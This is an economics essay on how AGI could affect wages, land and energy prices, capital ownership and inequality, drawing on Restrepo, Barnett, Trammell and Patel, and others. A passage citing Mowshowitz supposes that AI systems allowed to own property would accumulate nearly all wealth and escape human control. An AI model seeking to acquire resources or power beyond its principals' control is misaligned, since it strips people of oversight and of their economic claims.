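Suppose that 1% of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI. By constant returns, these people would produce 1% of what the whole workforce produced before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose what they add to output now, which under perfect competition equals their present wages. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot increase the total. What these people would produce in the zone therefore cannot exceed what they earn outside it:

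$$W_{\text{AGI}} \geq W_{\text{before}}.$$

Nobody has to live in the zone for this to hold, as long as moving there is possible.

In Restrepo's proof, "before" means an economy with no compute, which is the only kind of capital in the model. The proof therefore shows only that workers would earn at least what they could produce without machines, which may be much less than they earn now. Thompson and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

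We can extend the argument to an economy that starts out with some compute, $Q_0$. People in the zone would have to take their share of it with them, so the rest of the economy would lose its output as well as theirs. If the return on a unit of compute goes from $A_0$ to $A_1$, the guarantee becomes

$$W_1 \geq W_0 - (A_1 - A_0)\,Q_0.$$

Wages don't fall if AGI lowers the return on compute, but they may if it raises the return. For example, if workers earn 60, owners of compute earn 40 and the return on compute rises by half, owners then earn 60. Total income may still be only 100, so workers are sure of only 40. The interest rate poses the same problem in Caselli and Manning's model.

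The online essay *Wages under superintelligence* bases its argument on this problem. If AI gets more out of each unit of capital than people do in every task, firms using AI can always outbid people for that capital. People can then no longer afford machines to work with and earn only what they can make with their bare hands, even if the stock of machines grows quickly. This is compatible with Restrepo's proof, which guarantees workers roughly what they could earn without machines. A reader objects in the comments that groups such as the Amish already live well in their own economies, but a household without the farms and tools such communities own would have less to retreat to.

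Restrepo admits that the argument also fails if other inputs are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and the returns to land and similar factors would still rise in total, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That holds for the population as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land could face both lower wages and higher rent. If such inputs are scarce enough, wages could even fall below what a person needs to live on, which Barnett (2025) considers possible in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

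In the podcast, Fradkin calls the idea that people could just break away "a ridiculous argument". Benzell objects that the model leaves out investment in equipment for human workers, which could disappear if building robots were more profitable. Both still expect real wages to be higher a century after AGI than today. Before discussing the model, Benzell put the chance at 70% and Fradkin at 80%. Benzell changed that estimate by one percentage point after reading the proof.

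Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. Restrepo's equation covers every step from work to what people value, and people who get richer do not buy more of everything in the same proportions. They spend a larger share of their income on things like health care and education, have enough of some goods, and want others partly because few people can have them. The three economists also doubt that firms would keep paying workers what they add to output if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

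### Two routes to full automation

Restrepo describes two extreme ways of reaching the AGI economy. In one, people work out how to automate tasks early on, but compute is scarce, so firms wait until automation is worth the cost. For example, suppose bookkeepers enter data, prepare accounts and advise clients. Machines take over data entry first if it needs the least compute. While some bookkeepers still enter data, their wage falls along with the value of compute. Once they have all moved to the other two tasks, the wage rises again because the growing economy needs more accounts and advice. The same thing happens when machines take over preparing accounts. Machines start giving advice only when bookkeepers' pay has risen to the cost of the compute needed to replace them, and from then on bookkeepers' pay follows that cost. Total wages rise throughout, although individual wages fall at times.

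In the other, compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate certain tasks. As soon as someone finds a method, firms adopt it, employment in that task drops, and wages can jump up or down. If advice is the last task left to bookkeepers, its scarcity may make it very well paid until someone finds a way to automate it. Their pay then drops immediately to the cost of the compute that can do the task. Total wages can fall too. Each new method creates a valuable use for compute, which can raise its return, and the extended no-AGI-zone guarantee weakens when that return rises.

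Both routes end at the same wages, but households have to pay their bills in the meantime. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can fall for a long time if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

Thompson and colleagues expect too little compute to hold back automation of some tasks and missing algorithms to hold back others. They mainly object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and they cite an estimate that people would stay cheaper than automation for many visual tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. If compute is the main limit, full automation could take a long time, but wages would adjust more smoothly. More spending can make up for slower chip improvement for a while, though. Yango cites an estimate that US spending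 on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025.

### Who can lose while total wages rise

All of these guarantees concern total or average wages, except Caselli and Manning's result for workers who can change occupation freely. Suppose 100 workers earn 50 each. If wages fall to 45 for 80 of them and rise to 90 for the other 20, the average wage rises by 8%, from 50 to 54, even though four out of five workers are worse off.

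The losses may also be larger than competitive models suggest, because perfectly competitive models leave out jobs that pay people more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms have the strongest incentive to automate these jobs because the labor in them is so expensive. Workers then lose the extra pay, and demand for their kind of work also falls. Thompson and colleagues point to historical evidence that wages fall when automation mainly affects the most expert part of a job. A bookkeeper may therefore be better off if a machine takes over data entry, but probably not if it takes over advising clients.

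Caselli and Manning point out that if average wages rise, the government could compensate every worker who loses by taxing only the workers who gain, without taxing robots. They concede that this may be politically difficult, especially if the winners and losers live in different countries.

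## The case that land and energy could become too expensive for wage earners

In most models where workers gain as a group, labor is the one input that investment cannot expand. Machines that can do everything people do would end the scarcity of labor, and land, energy or raw materials might limit production instead. Barnett, writing for the research organization Epoch AI in January 2025, argued that wages could then fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. He put the chance of this at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125.

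This forecast covers only wages, but Barnett is broadly optimistic that people will live comfortably on investments, government support and charity. His odds are guesses rather than results of a model, and they already account for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers.

### A thousand times more workers on the same land

A simplified version of Barnett's model leaves out buildings and tools:

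$$Y = A\,T^{0.3}(L+M)^{0.7}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of workers and $M$ is the number of machines, each of which does the work of one person. $T$ is land, which also stands in for energy and anything else in fixed supply. Under competition, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

$$w = 0.7\,A\left(\frac{T}{L+M}\right)^{0.3}$$

Suppose the economy starts with no machines and an output of 100, of which workers receive 70 and landowners 30. Machines then join the workers and expand the total workforce a thousandfold, while the amount of land stays the same. Output rises 126-fold, but the wage falls to $1000^{-0.3}$ of its old level, or about one eighth.

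| | Output | Workers | Machine owners | Landowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Workforce grows 1,000-fold | 12,589 | 8.8 | 8,804 | 3,777 |
| Technology also improves about eightfold | 100,000 | 70 | 69,930 | 30,000 |

Machine owners and landowners receive the 61 that workers lose, along with all the extra output. But machine owners must pay to build and maintain their machines. If firms keep adding machines until the last one barely covers its cost, most of the real surplus goes to the owners of land and energy.

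An eightfold improvement in technology brings the wage back to where it started, but land rents are then 1,000 times higher. Workers can buy as much of the average product as before and only a thousandth as much land. The ratio of the wage to the rent on a unit of land is

$$\frac{w}{r} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\cdot\frac{T}{L+M},$$

which does not contain $A$ at all. General technical progress therefore cannot make land more affordable for wage earners in this model. They would need more usable land, or ways of living and eating that take up less of it.

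Barnett expects AI to speed up innovation, perhaps enough to keep wages rising for many years. He thinks innovation must eventually end because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation ends, each additional machine lowers the wage.

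That seems right about the very distant future, but it does little to support odds for 2045 or 2125, because a century of 1% growth would not even triple productivity. For 2045, Barnett relies more on limits to ordinary infrastructure. Computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking, so AI workers could multiply much faster than the factories and roads they need. Yango derives a wage formula of the same form for an economy in which people and AI share a stock of ordinary capital. Barnett concedes that AI could also help build infrastructure faster, which would ease this shortage but not a shortage of land.

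### Workers who cost more than machines

When only people can work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting labor shortage raises wages. Machines remove this floor because firms can keep adding them as long as each one produces enough to cover its upkeep, even if a person could not live on that amount.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call this outcome the "economic redundancy" of labor. In its strong form, machines can do every economically valuable task for less than it costs to keep a person alive. If a person needs $30 a day to survive and a machine does the same work for $10, the machine's cost caps the wage at $10, which is too little to live on.

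Even a very expensive machine's cost could fall to the subsistence cost fairly soon if it kept halving every two years. Falling from $c_m$ to the subsistence cost $c_0$ would take $2\log_2(c_m/c_0)$ years. Going from $1 billion to $1,000 takes about 20 halvings, or 40 years. Land and energy prices could prevent costs from continuing to halve at that pace if machines use a lot of both.

Korinek and Juelfs also describe a weaker form, in which the market wage could fall below subsistence under partial automation, even though some work still needs people. They imagine an economy where someone has to switch on the machines each morning. That job is essential, but a second person adds almost nothing, so competition for it can push its pay very low. Essential work therefore protects wages only if it needs many people.

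"Nostalgic jobs" might employ enough people to keep land and energy affordable for wage earners. These are jobs that people may want a human to do, such as priest or judge, even if a machine does the work better and more cheaply. For such jobs to last, people must be able to tell whether a human did the work, still care about the difference, and have enough income to pay for it.

A large fall in wages does not by itself make labor redundant, because the cost of subsistence can fall too. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, puts average pay today at about 20 times subsistence. If average pay fell to one eighth of its current level, the average worker would still earn 2.5 times what they need to survive, provided necessities became no more expensive relative to other goods. In the fixed-land example, the workforce would have to grow about 22,000-fold to bring the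 average wage down to subsistence. Low-paid workers would reach subsistence much sooner, and so would everyone else if necessities became relatively expensive, as Korinek thinks food, energy and housing might.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists correctly reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they give up less than machines do to produce it. However, this advantage does not guarantee any particular wage.

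Suppose a machine can cook 10 meals or write 100 pages of software in an hour, while a person can cook one meal or write one page. In the time it takes to cook a meal, a person could write one page and a machine could write ten. If a meal trades for five pages, both the person and the machine's owner gain. The person gets five pages for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gets a meal for five pages instead of ten.

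Now suppose the machine costs $1 an hour to run. It can cook a meal for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that for an hour of cooking. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods and sets the price between them. A meal would then trade for ten pages, which is the best price the person could get, but the wage would still be 10 cents an hour.

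Korinek and Juelfs observe that trade theory usually takes a country's workers as given, regardless of whether their pay covers the cost of keeping them alive. Korinek gives the example of horses, which still have a comparative advantage over people in some work but lost most of their economic value because of the combustion engine.

The theory guarantees that people do at least as well by trading as by producing on their own, but someone with no land or tools can produce almost nothing alone. This also limits the protection from Restrepo's no-AGI zone.

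### Why full automation might not lower wages

Trammell (2025) notes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that nearly every economic model implies full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labor's share of it. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

Trammell thinks that robots able to do a person's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity would not necessarily lower wages, though many people find it obvious that they would. If a kilowatt-hour can produce as much as a day of human work, power companies can charge a high price for it, and the person's day need not be worth any less. Adding robots is then like adding people to the workforce. Wages can stay the same if equipment expands in step with the workforce, but they fall if each new robot makes other workers less productive, for instance by leaving less land or energy for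 each of them.

Wages can even rise if machines are good substitutes for people but not perfect ones. Trammell gives the example

$$Y = \left(\sqrt{AK}+\sqrt{BL}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is capital, including robots, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive capital and labor are. This economy can produce without any workers at all. Set $A$ and $B$ to 1, and start with 100 workers and 100 units of capital. Output is 400 and each worker earns 2. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 12,100 and each worker earns 11. Labor's share has dropped from 50% to 9%, yet a worker can buy 5.5 times as much.

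*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026) shows that labor income need not vanish as the last tasks that require people disappear, if capital or the technology that helps workers grows fast enough. In its main example, the effect of adding AI workers depends on how easily they replace people and how much income goes to other capital.

The same algebra applies to land. If land receives a fraction $s$ of income, more machines raise wages as long as

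$$\sigma < \frac{1}{s},$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily employers switch between people and machines. At $\sigma = 3$, a 1% rise in the relative cost of human work leads them to use about 3% less of it relative to machine work. If land receives 30% of income, wages fall once $\sigma$ exceeds 3.3. If it receives 5%, $\sigma$ has to exceed 20. Barnett's machines are perfect substitutes, for which $\sigma$ is infinite, so wages fall in his model however small land's share is.

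In the comments on Trammell's post, Barnett wrote that he and Trammell had identified almost the same conditions for falling wages, but he finds them more plausible than Trammell does. Trammell replied that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett about another danger, which does not require scarce land.

Suppose investors can put capital either into robots that work alone or into equipment for people, and a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the equipment's owners. If robots become four times as productive, investors take equipment away from people until each remaining unit earns four times as much as before. Each person is left with an eighth of the old equipment and half the old wage. Doubling the productivity of human work would restore the wage. The essay *Wages under superintelligence* makes a stronger version of this argument.

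### Is AI just another kind of capital?

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, objected that Barnett should have treated AI as capital rather than as extra labor. More machinery has raised wages throughout the industrial era. Crawford expects people to move up to managing teams of AI agents, and then to running companies staffed by them.

This is a reasonable picture of partial automation, where people still supervise the machines. Under full automation, the effect on wages depends on whether a machine adds to what workers can do or does their work instead, regardless of whether we call it capital or labor. Crawford accepts that AI may eventually run companies too, and suggests that people might then live on what they own. That would address the worry about welfare but would not prevent wages from falling.

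Crawford also dismisses the argument from physical limits, since a civilization that had reached them could easily meet everyone's needs. It probably could, but people without wages would still need some claim on what it produced. A reader of the Roots of Progress newsletter complained that Crawford ignores land. The reader expects land to become more important as productivity grows, and landowners to take as much of the gain as they can unless a land tax redistributes it.

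The supply of land and energy may be less fixed than the example assumes, as Restrepo argues. High land prices have already encouraged people to build skyscrapers, Korinek notes, and nuclear fusion might one day provide far more energy. Data centers can also go where few people would want to live or farm.

However, the expansion would have to be very large. Tripling the usable land in the example raises the wage from about one eighth of its old level to just over one sixth. Without better technology, land would have to grow a thousandfold to match the growth in machines. Thompson and colleagues make the related point that Restrepo's results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers.

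### What natural resources earn now

In the fixed-land example, landowners receive 30% of income. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) finds that the actual share of world income paid for natural resources is below 5%, and was about 3% in 2019. The share did not trend upward over half a century in which the world's population doubled. The estimate covers fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture but not urban land, so it is weak evidence about the cost of the land under people's homes.

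If resources receive 5% of total income, a thousandfold larger workforce would lower the wage by 29%, and a 41% improvement in technology would offset the loss. The workforce would have to grow by a factor of about $10^{18}$ for the wage to fall to one eighth of its original level. Trammell likewise considers resource scarcity a weak force for now because resources receive so little of total income.

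Larger populations also produce more ideas. Eden and Kuruc use estimates that a 1% larger population raises long-run productivity by 0.2–0.5%, while the loss from spreading resources more thinly is only about 0.03%. If machines contributed to research as people do, a thousandfold larger workforce would improve technology between 4-fold and 32-fold. The eightfold improvement that keeps wages from falling even with a 30% land share is within that range. But these estimates are for human populations near their historical size, and nobody has observed a research workforce grow a thousandfold.

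Barnett's best answer is that resources' share of income might not stay small. Land was the most valuable input before the Industrial Revolution, according to Korinek. The calculations above hold that share constant, which assumes that firms can fairly easily use less of a resource as it becomes scarce. Suppose instead that a 10% rise in the relative price of resources made firms use only about 5% less of them relative to other inputs. A thousandfold expansion of the workforce would then raise resources' share of income from 5% to 98% and reduce the wage to about 1/2,600 of its old level.

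There is some historical evidence against such a severe outcome. Eden and Kuruc show that labor and capital have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish since 1970. If firms found resources very hard to replace, the resource share should have risen, unless new technology happened to reduce the need for them at about the pace required to offset this. But we cannot infer from fifty years of moderate growth how easily firms could economize on resources after a thousandfold expansion.

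The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect scarce land or raw materials to make wages collapse by 2045. A shortage of power plants or factories, or investors moving capital away from human workers, seems a more plausible cause by then. Barnett's longer-run argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns an economy with far more machines than any in the historical data.

### Signs that the constraint is starting to bind

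A sustained rise in the share of income going to resource owners would be an early sign. Our World in Data's *Total natural resource rents* (2025) tracks much of this share, covering oil, gas, coal, minerals and forests. Farmland and urban land need separate measures. For each commodity, the World Bank's method multiplies the quantity extracted by the difference between the price and the average cost of extraction, then divides by GDP. An oil shock could explain a one-year jump, but it would less easily explain a rise over many years, across several resources and alongside rapid growth in AI use.

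The size of the share also determines how fast technology has to improve. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall when

$$s \times \text{growth of workers and machines} > \text{growth of technology}.$$

If the combined workforce of people and machines grew by 50% a year, technology would have to improve by about 2% a year with a resource share of 5%, or about 13% a year with a share of 30%, to keep wages from falling.

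For households, a more direct measure is how many hours of work it takes to buy a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a kilogram of grain. The hours needed to buy electricity could rise temporarily while utilities build power plants and grid connections. Our World in Data explains that when firms can produce more of a good, competition expands supply until the extra profit disappears, but resources in fixed supply can keep earning far more than they cost to produce. The evidence for Barnett's mechanism would be much stronger if electricity stayed expensive relative to wages after utilities had had years to build, and most of the price went to the owners of sites, fuels or minerals.

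## The case that ownership will decide who benefits

Even if land and energy stay plentiful, what households own could come to matter far more than what they earn. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue that once machines can do all the work, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute heavily. Trammell has also argued that full automation would greatly reduce labor's share of income but need not lower wages.

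The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich families save more of their income than poor ones and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, who start from this argument, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

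As long as machines need people to use them, each extra machine adds less than the one before, just as a worker with two hands gets less out of a third hammer than out of the first two. The return on capital therefore falls as capital accumulates, while wages rise.

What happens to the capital share depends on how fast the return falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 400, which earns 10%, and savers then double the amount of capital:

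| | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Capital doubles, return falls to 4% | 126 | 32 | 94 | 25% |
| Capital doubles, return falls to 9% | 138 | 72 | 66 | 52% |

If the return falls to 4%, owners earn less from their capital than before, even though they have twice as much of it. Economists call labor and capital gross complements when accumulating capital lowers the capital share, as it does here, and gross substitutes when it raises the share, as it would if the return fell only to 9%. Workers gain either way, but far more when the two are complements.

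Piketty's argument requires labor and capital to have been gross substitutes all along. Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that the two have been gross complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports this view most firmly for the US. They also point out that the capital share in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

Joseph Stiglitz makes the same objection in the Stone Center's *Joseph Stiglitz Transcript* (2026). His PhD thesis described runaway accumulation by the rich, but only as a first stage. Diminishing returns would then push the interest rate below the growth rate of the economy, and the rich would stop pulling ahead.

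Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, now emphasizes a long movement toward equality since the late 18th century. He credits it mainly to revolts, social movements and the institutions they won, such as universal suffrage and progressive taxes. If he is right, full automation would remove an economic check on inequality, but political checks could survive.

### What full automation changes

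If robots can use tools and build more robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits what capital can produce. Extra capital then keeps earning a good return however much of it there is, and owners' income can outgrow wages indefinitely. Trammell and Patel conclude that the share of income going to capital would approach 100%. In a note added in January 2026, they explained that people might still work, and might even earn very high wages, but nobody would need their labor to produce the things people value.

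Trammell later said in a June 2026 episode of Patel's podcast that this could go either way. People might quickly have enough of everything machines make and spend their extra money on things they want from a human, but he doubts this because new kinds of goods keep appearing. Someone in medieval Mongolia might have expected people with enough yurts, yogurt and horses to spend the rest of their income on singers, but singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

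### Who owns capital now

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Formally, it is the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average amount:

$$G = \frac{\text{average of } |x_i - x_j|}{2\,\bar{x}}$$

If a tenth of the population owned everything in equal parts and everyone else owned nothing, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9.

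Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. No direct estimate exists for publicly traded stock, but they calculate that the coefficient is probably well over 0.9. The wealthiest 1% own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half of the country owns 1%. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe at least as much as they own.

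Wealth as a whole is much less concentrated than stock, partly because it includes houses. In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of wealth, the top tenth hold 59%, and the top tenth of a percent hold 15%.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached one. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, suggesting 0.95 as an illustration, because poorer households have much of their wealth in houses, which they think will gain little value from automation. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

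### Why the gap could keep widening

Inequality would settle at that level if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Suppose instead that two families live entirely on their investments. One has $1 million, earns 10% a year and saves half of its income, so its wealth grows by 5% a year. The other has $10 million, earns 12% and saves 80% of its income, so its wealth grows by 9.6%.

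After 50 years, the first family has about $11.5 million and the second about $980 million. The second family started out 10 times richer and is now 85 times richer. But the first family can spend more than 11 times as much as it could at the start.

In the past, heirs often squandered family fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect more families to prevent this with trusts that limit what heirs can spend. Alex Imas objected on the podcast that rich people usually accumulate wealth to do something with it, such as building libraries. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, since their wealth would outgrow everyone else's. That seems right, but it could take a long time. If a group started with 1% of all wealth, and its wealth grew at the second family's pace while everyone else's grew at the first family's, the group would need about 107 years to own half.

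The rich can also earn more because some investments are closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Large investors can afford to investigate such a company before buying, so the company can often sell them shares for more than the public would pay.

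### Did the public miss out on AI companies?

Trammell and Patel's example of a closed investment was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They wrote that an ordinary American could not buy a direct stake through a retirement account, but "the sultan of Oman can". This stopped being true about six months later, when SpaceX went public in June 2026. The private-investment platform Allocations (2026) describes SpaceX as a conglomerate that includes xAI.

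Anthropic followed with its IPO on November 19, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). So the public can now buy shares in at least some leading AI companies, although OpenAI had not yet listed (Palazzolo, *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*).

However, it missed much of the growth. The broker IG (2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $965 billion in May, while the company was still private. Allocations says that Americans had to be accredited investors to buy shares directly during that time, for example by earning more than $200,000 a year. By the close of the first day of trading, investors who got shares at the offer price had gained 17%, while those who bought at the opening market price of $111.50 had lost 13%.

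Small investors had some indirect access. Several investment trusts open to the British public already held shares in Anthropic, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the investors that gained, so their shareholders also had a small stake.

*Anthropic IPO* (2026), from the consumer-finance site Financer, reports that individual investors received less than 20% of the shares on offer. The whole offering was about 7.5% of the company at Cameron's closing value of $1.27 trillion, so individuals got less than 1.5% of the company at the offer price.

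By comparison, Anthropic's employees, who numbered about 5,300, held stock and options worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that founders and early staff can become rich without inheriting anything, which slows the growth of old fortunes. They expect this to stop once machines do the work of entrepreneurs. Philanthropy could also break up fortunes. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*.

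Even before Anthropic listed, Trammell had become fairly relaxed about access. In the June podcast, he said that owning a broad slice of the economy was "already not that hard", because private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of all but the smallest US firms. Patel was more worried that a few companies would make most of the gains and that ordinary portfolios would hold too little of those companies. But a stock market listing does not remove the main obstacle for the quarter of Americans without net wealth, who have little or nothing to invest.

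### Must the capital share reach 100%?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise the capital share, but he thinks Trammell and Patel jump too quickly from a rising share to one that approaches 100%. He suggests it might stop at 70% or 80%. People add to the stock of machines only if the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting, and he thinks AI will make machines depreciate faster because each new model makes the last one less valuable. If a robot loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% on top, it has to earn 33% a year. For capital to grow without limit, robots must keep earning that much however many there are.

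The argument about depreciation is weaker than it looks, because the 33% applies to a falling price. Suppose a $100,000 robot loses 5% of its value a year to wear and 25% because new robots keep getting cheaper. It has to earn 33% of its price, or $33,000, in its first year. After ten years of these price declines, an equally capable new robot costs about $5,600 and has to earn only about $1,900 a year. Rapid obsolescence therefore makes it easier to keep adding robots.

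Albrecht makes a stronger argument when he says that a scarce input such as land could stop capital from growing. But if robots could fully replace people, much of the income would then go to landowners rather than workers, as in Barnett's model.

Inequality could become extreme even if the capital share stayed well below 100%. If it rose to 75% and people owned capital in the same proportions as they now own public stock, the wealthiest tenth would receive about 70% of national income from capital alone. The poorer half would receive less than 1% of national income from capital and would depend on their share of the 25% that went to wages.

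Albrecht also thinks the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel propose would hurt workers. If savers insist on the same after-tax return, they will supply less capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. This is a serious objection under partial automation, but it matters much less once few people live on their wages.

### Whether owners would keep control

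In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds those premises very unlikely. Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep control of machines far more capable than themselves, and that today's property rights will survive. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and end up with nearly everything. If voters stayed in control, he expects they would redistribute on a massive scale.

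These objections make it less likely that today's shareholders will own the wealth of the future, but they give little reassurance to people without assets. Mowshowitz points out that if neither their work nor their votes mattered, these people would depend on the charity of whoever was in charge.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if the economy no longer needed workers, because ordinary people might still be able to cause enough damage to demand a say. They compare democracy to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to get from a gym. A reader replied that the weapons they have in mind, such as engineered viruses, would be more of a threat to people than to a state run by machines.

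In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Paul Krugman (2026) worries that, well before full automation, a falling labor share will give more political power to the small class of extremely wealthy people who own so much of the capital. He argues that AI investment is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing, and that data centers employ very few people for the capital they use. He expects this to slow wage growth and thinks it could lower real wages, though he doubts it will cause mass unemployment.

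Krugman says labor's share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom, but Imas said on the podcast that the measured share might not have fallen at all if statisticians had kept their accounting methods constant. Oligarchy is a danger in either case, because if households came to rely on transfers, the people who would have to pay for them might be powerful enough to block them.

### What people with little capital could afford

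Trammell and Patel predict extreme inequality, which is not the same as absolute poverty. If wages disappeared, a group's income before transfers would be its share of capital income multiplied by the size of the economy. Suppose the poorer half of the population now receives 15% of national income, almost all of it as wages, and owns 1% of the capital. Output would have to grow about 15-fold before their capital paid them as much as they get today. If they owned 3%, it would have to grow fivefold.

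A household that owns nothing would get nothing from capital however large the economy became, so it would depend entirely on wages or transfers.

Trammell is more hopeful about people with some savings. He said on the podcast that even without redistribution, "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people". He reasoned that if machines were productive enough to replace most workers, investments would earn very high returns or machine-made goods would quickly become cheaper. At 30% a year, for example, $10,000 would grow to about $138,000 in ten years. But a family that had lost its wages might have to spend the $10,000 in the first few months.

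Mowshowitz thinks that if everything were left to the market, people without enough capital would starve even as prices fell. He adds that a very small tax could prevent this. If the economy became 100 times larger, 1% of its output would equal all of today's national income. Nearly everyone could then be much better off while the owners kept almost everything.

### Goods that only a few can have

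More output cannot give everyone the best seat in the theater. Economists call such a seat a positional good because its value depends on others having less of it, or a worse version. Membership in an exclusive club is another example, since the club would lose its appeal if everyone could join.

Suppose a town has ten houses with the best view, and they go to the ten highest bidders. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the same people get the same houses at about ten times the price. Suppose instead that a doctor in one of those houses becomes five times richer while shareholders become a thousand times richer. She can buy five times as many machine-made goods, but if she had to bid for her house again, shareholders would outbid her. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of competition over the world's most beautiful beaches, but not over ordinary family houses in Kansas City.

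Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When told there were 500 copies instead of one, they bid much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. Imas thinks people were paying for a connection with the artist, which more copies weakened. Rarity alone cannot explain the result, since it made no difference to the AI print. If Imas is right, some human work will stay scarce and expensive however much machines produce.

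How much concentrated ownership matters depends on whether people care about what they have or how they compare with others. The technology analyst Ben Thompson asks in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* why it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material desires. He accepts that people judge their lives by comparison, and that social media has made them feel worse off by showing them how the rich live. But he argues that if this side of human nature persists, so will the desire for human company and for work done by people, which would keep people employed.

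Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies. He cites a recent meta-analysis in *Nature* that found economic inequality does not by itself mean poor well-being or mental health. The meta-analysis covers societies as unequal as today's, so its finding may not apply to one with an income Gini of 0.95. Patel disagrees on principle. By Mowshowitz's account, Patel would object to the heirs of Google cofounder Larry Page owning galaxies even if everyone else had a real income of $10 million a year.

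A reader raised the same worry about relative standing in the comments on Trammell's earlier post on wages. Trammell guessed that for most people, much longer lives and a huge quantity of amazing goods would outweigh any jealousy, "but who knows".

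## Whether lower costs reach consumers or become profits

People who own no shares in AI companies can still gain from AI if it makes the things they buy cheaper. How much they gain depends on pass-through, the part of a cost reduction that reaches buyers as a lower price. Most models in which workers gain as a group assume perfect competition, so prices automatically fall when costs do.

When sellers have some market power, the price is the cost of making one more unit multiplied by the markup. If the cost goes from $c_0$ to $c_1$ and the markup from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, then

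$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}=\frac{c_1}{c_0}\times\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_0}.$$

If the cost falls by 80% while the markup (price divided by cost) doubles, the new price is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 times the old one. Buyers pay 60% less instead of 80% less.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $12. If its cost falls by 80% and its markup (price divided by cost) doubles, it will cost $2 to make and sell for $4.80. The seller's profit per unit rises from $2 to $2.80, but buyers still get $7.20 of the $8 saving. To keep the price at $12, the seller would need a markup of 6, and any competitor with similar costs would be tempted to undercut it. Sellers will therefore find it hard to keep very large cost reductions from buyers unless something stops competitors from entering.

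### Markups along the supply chain

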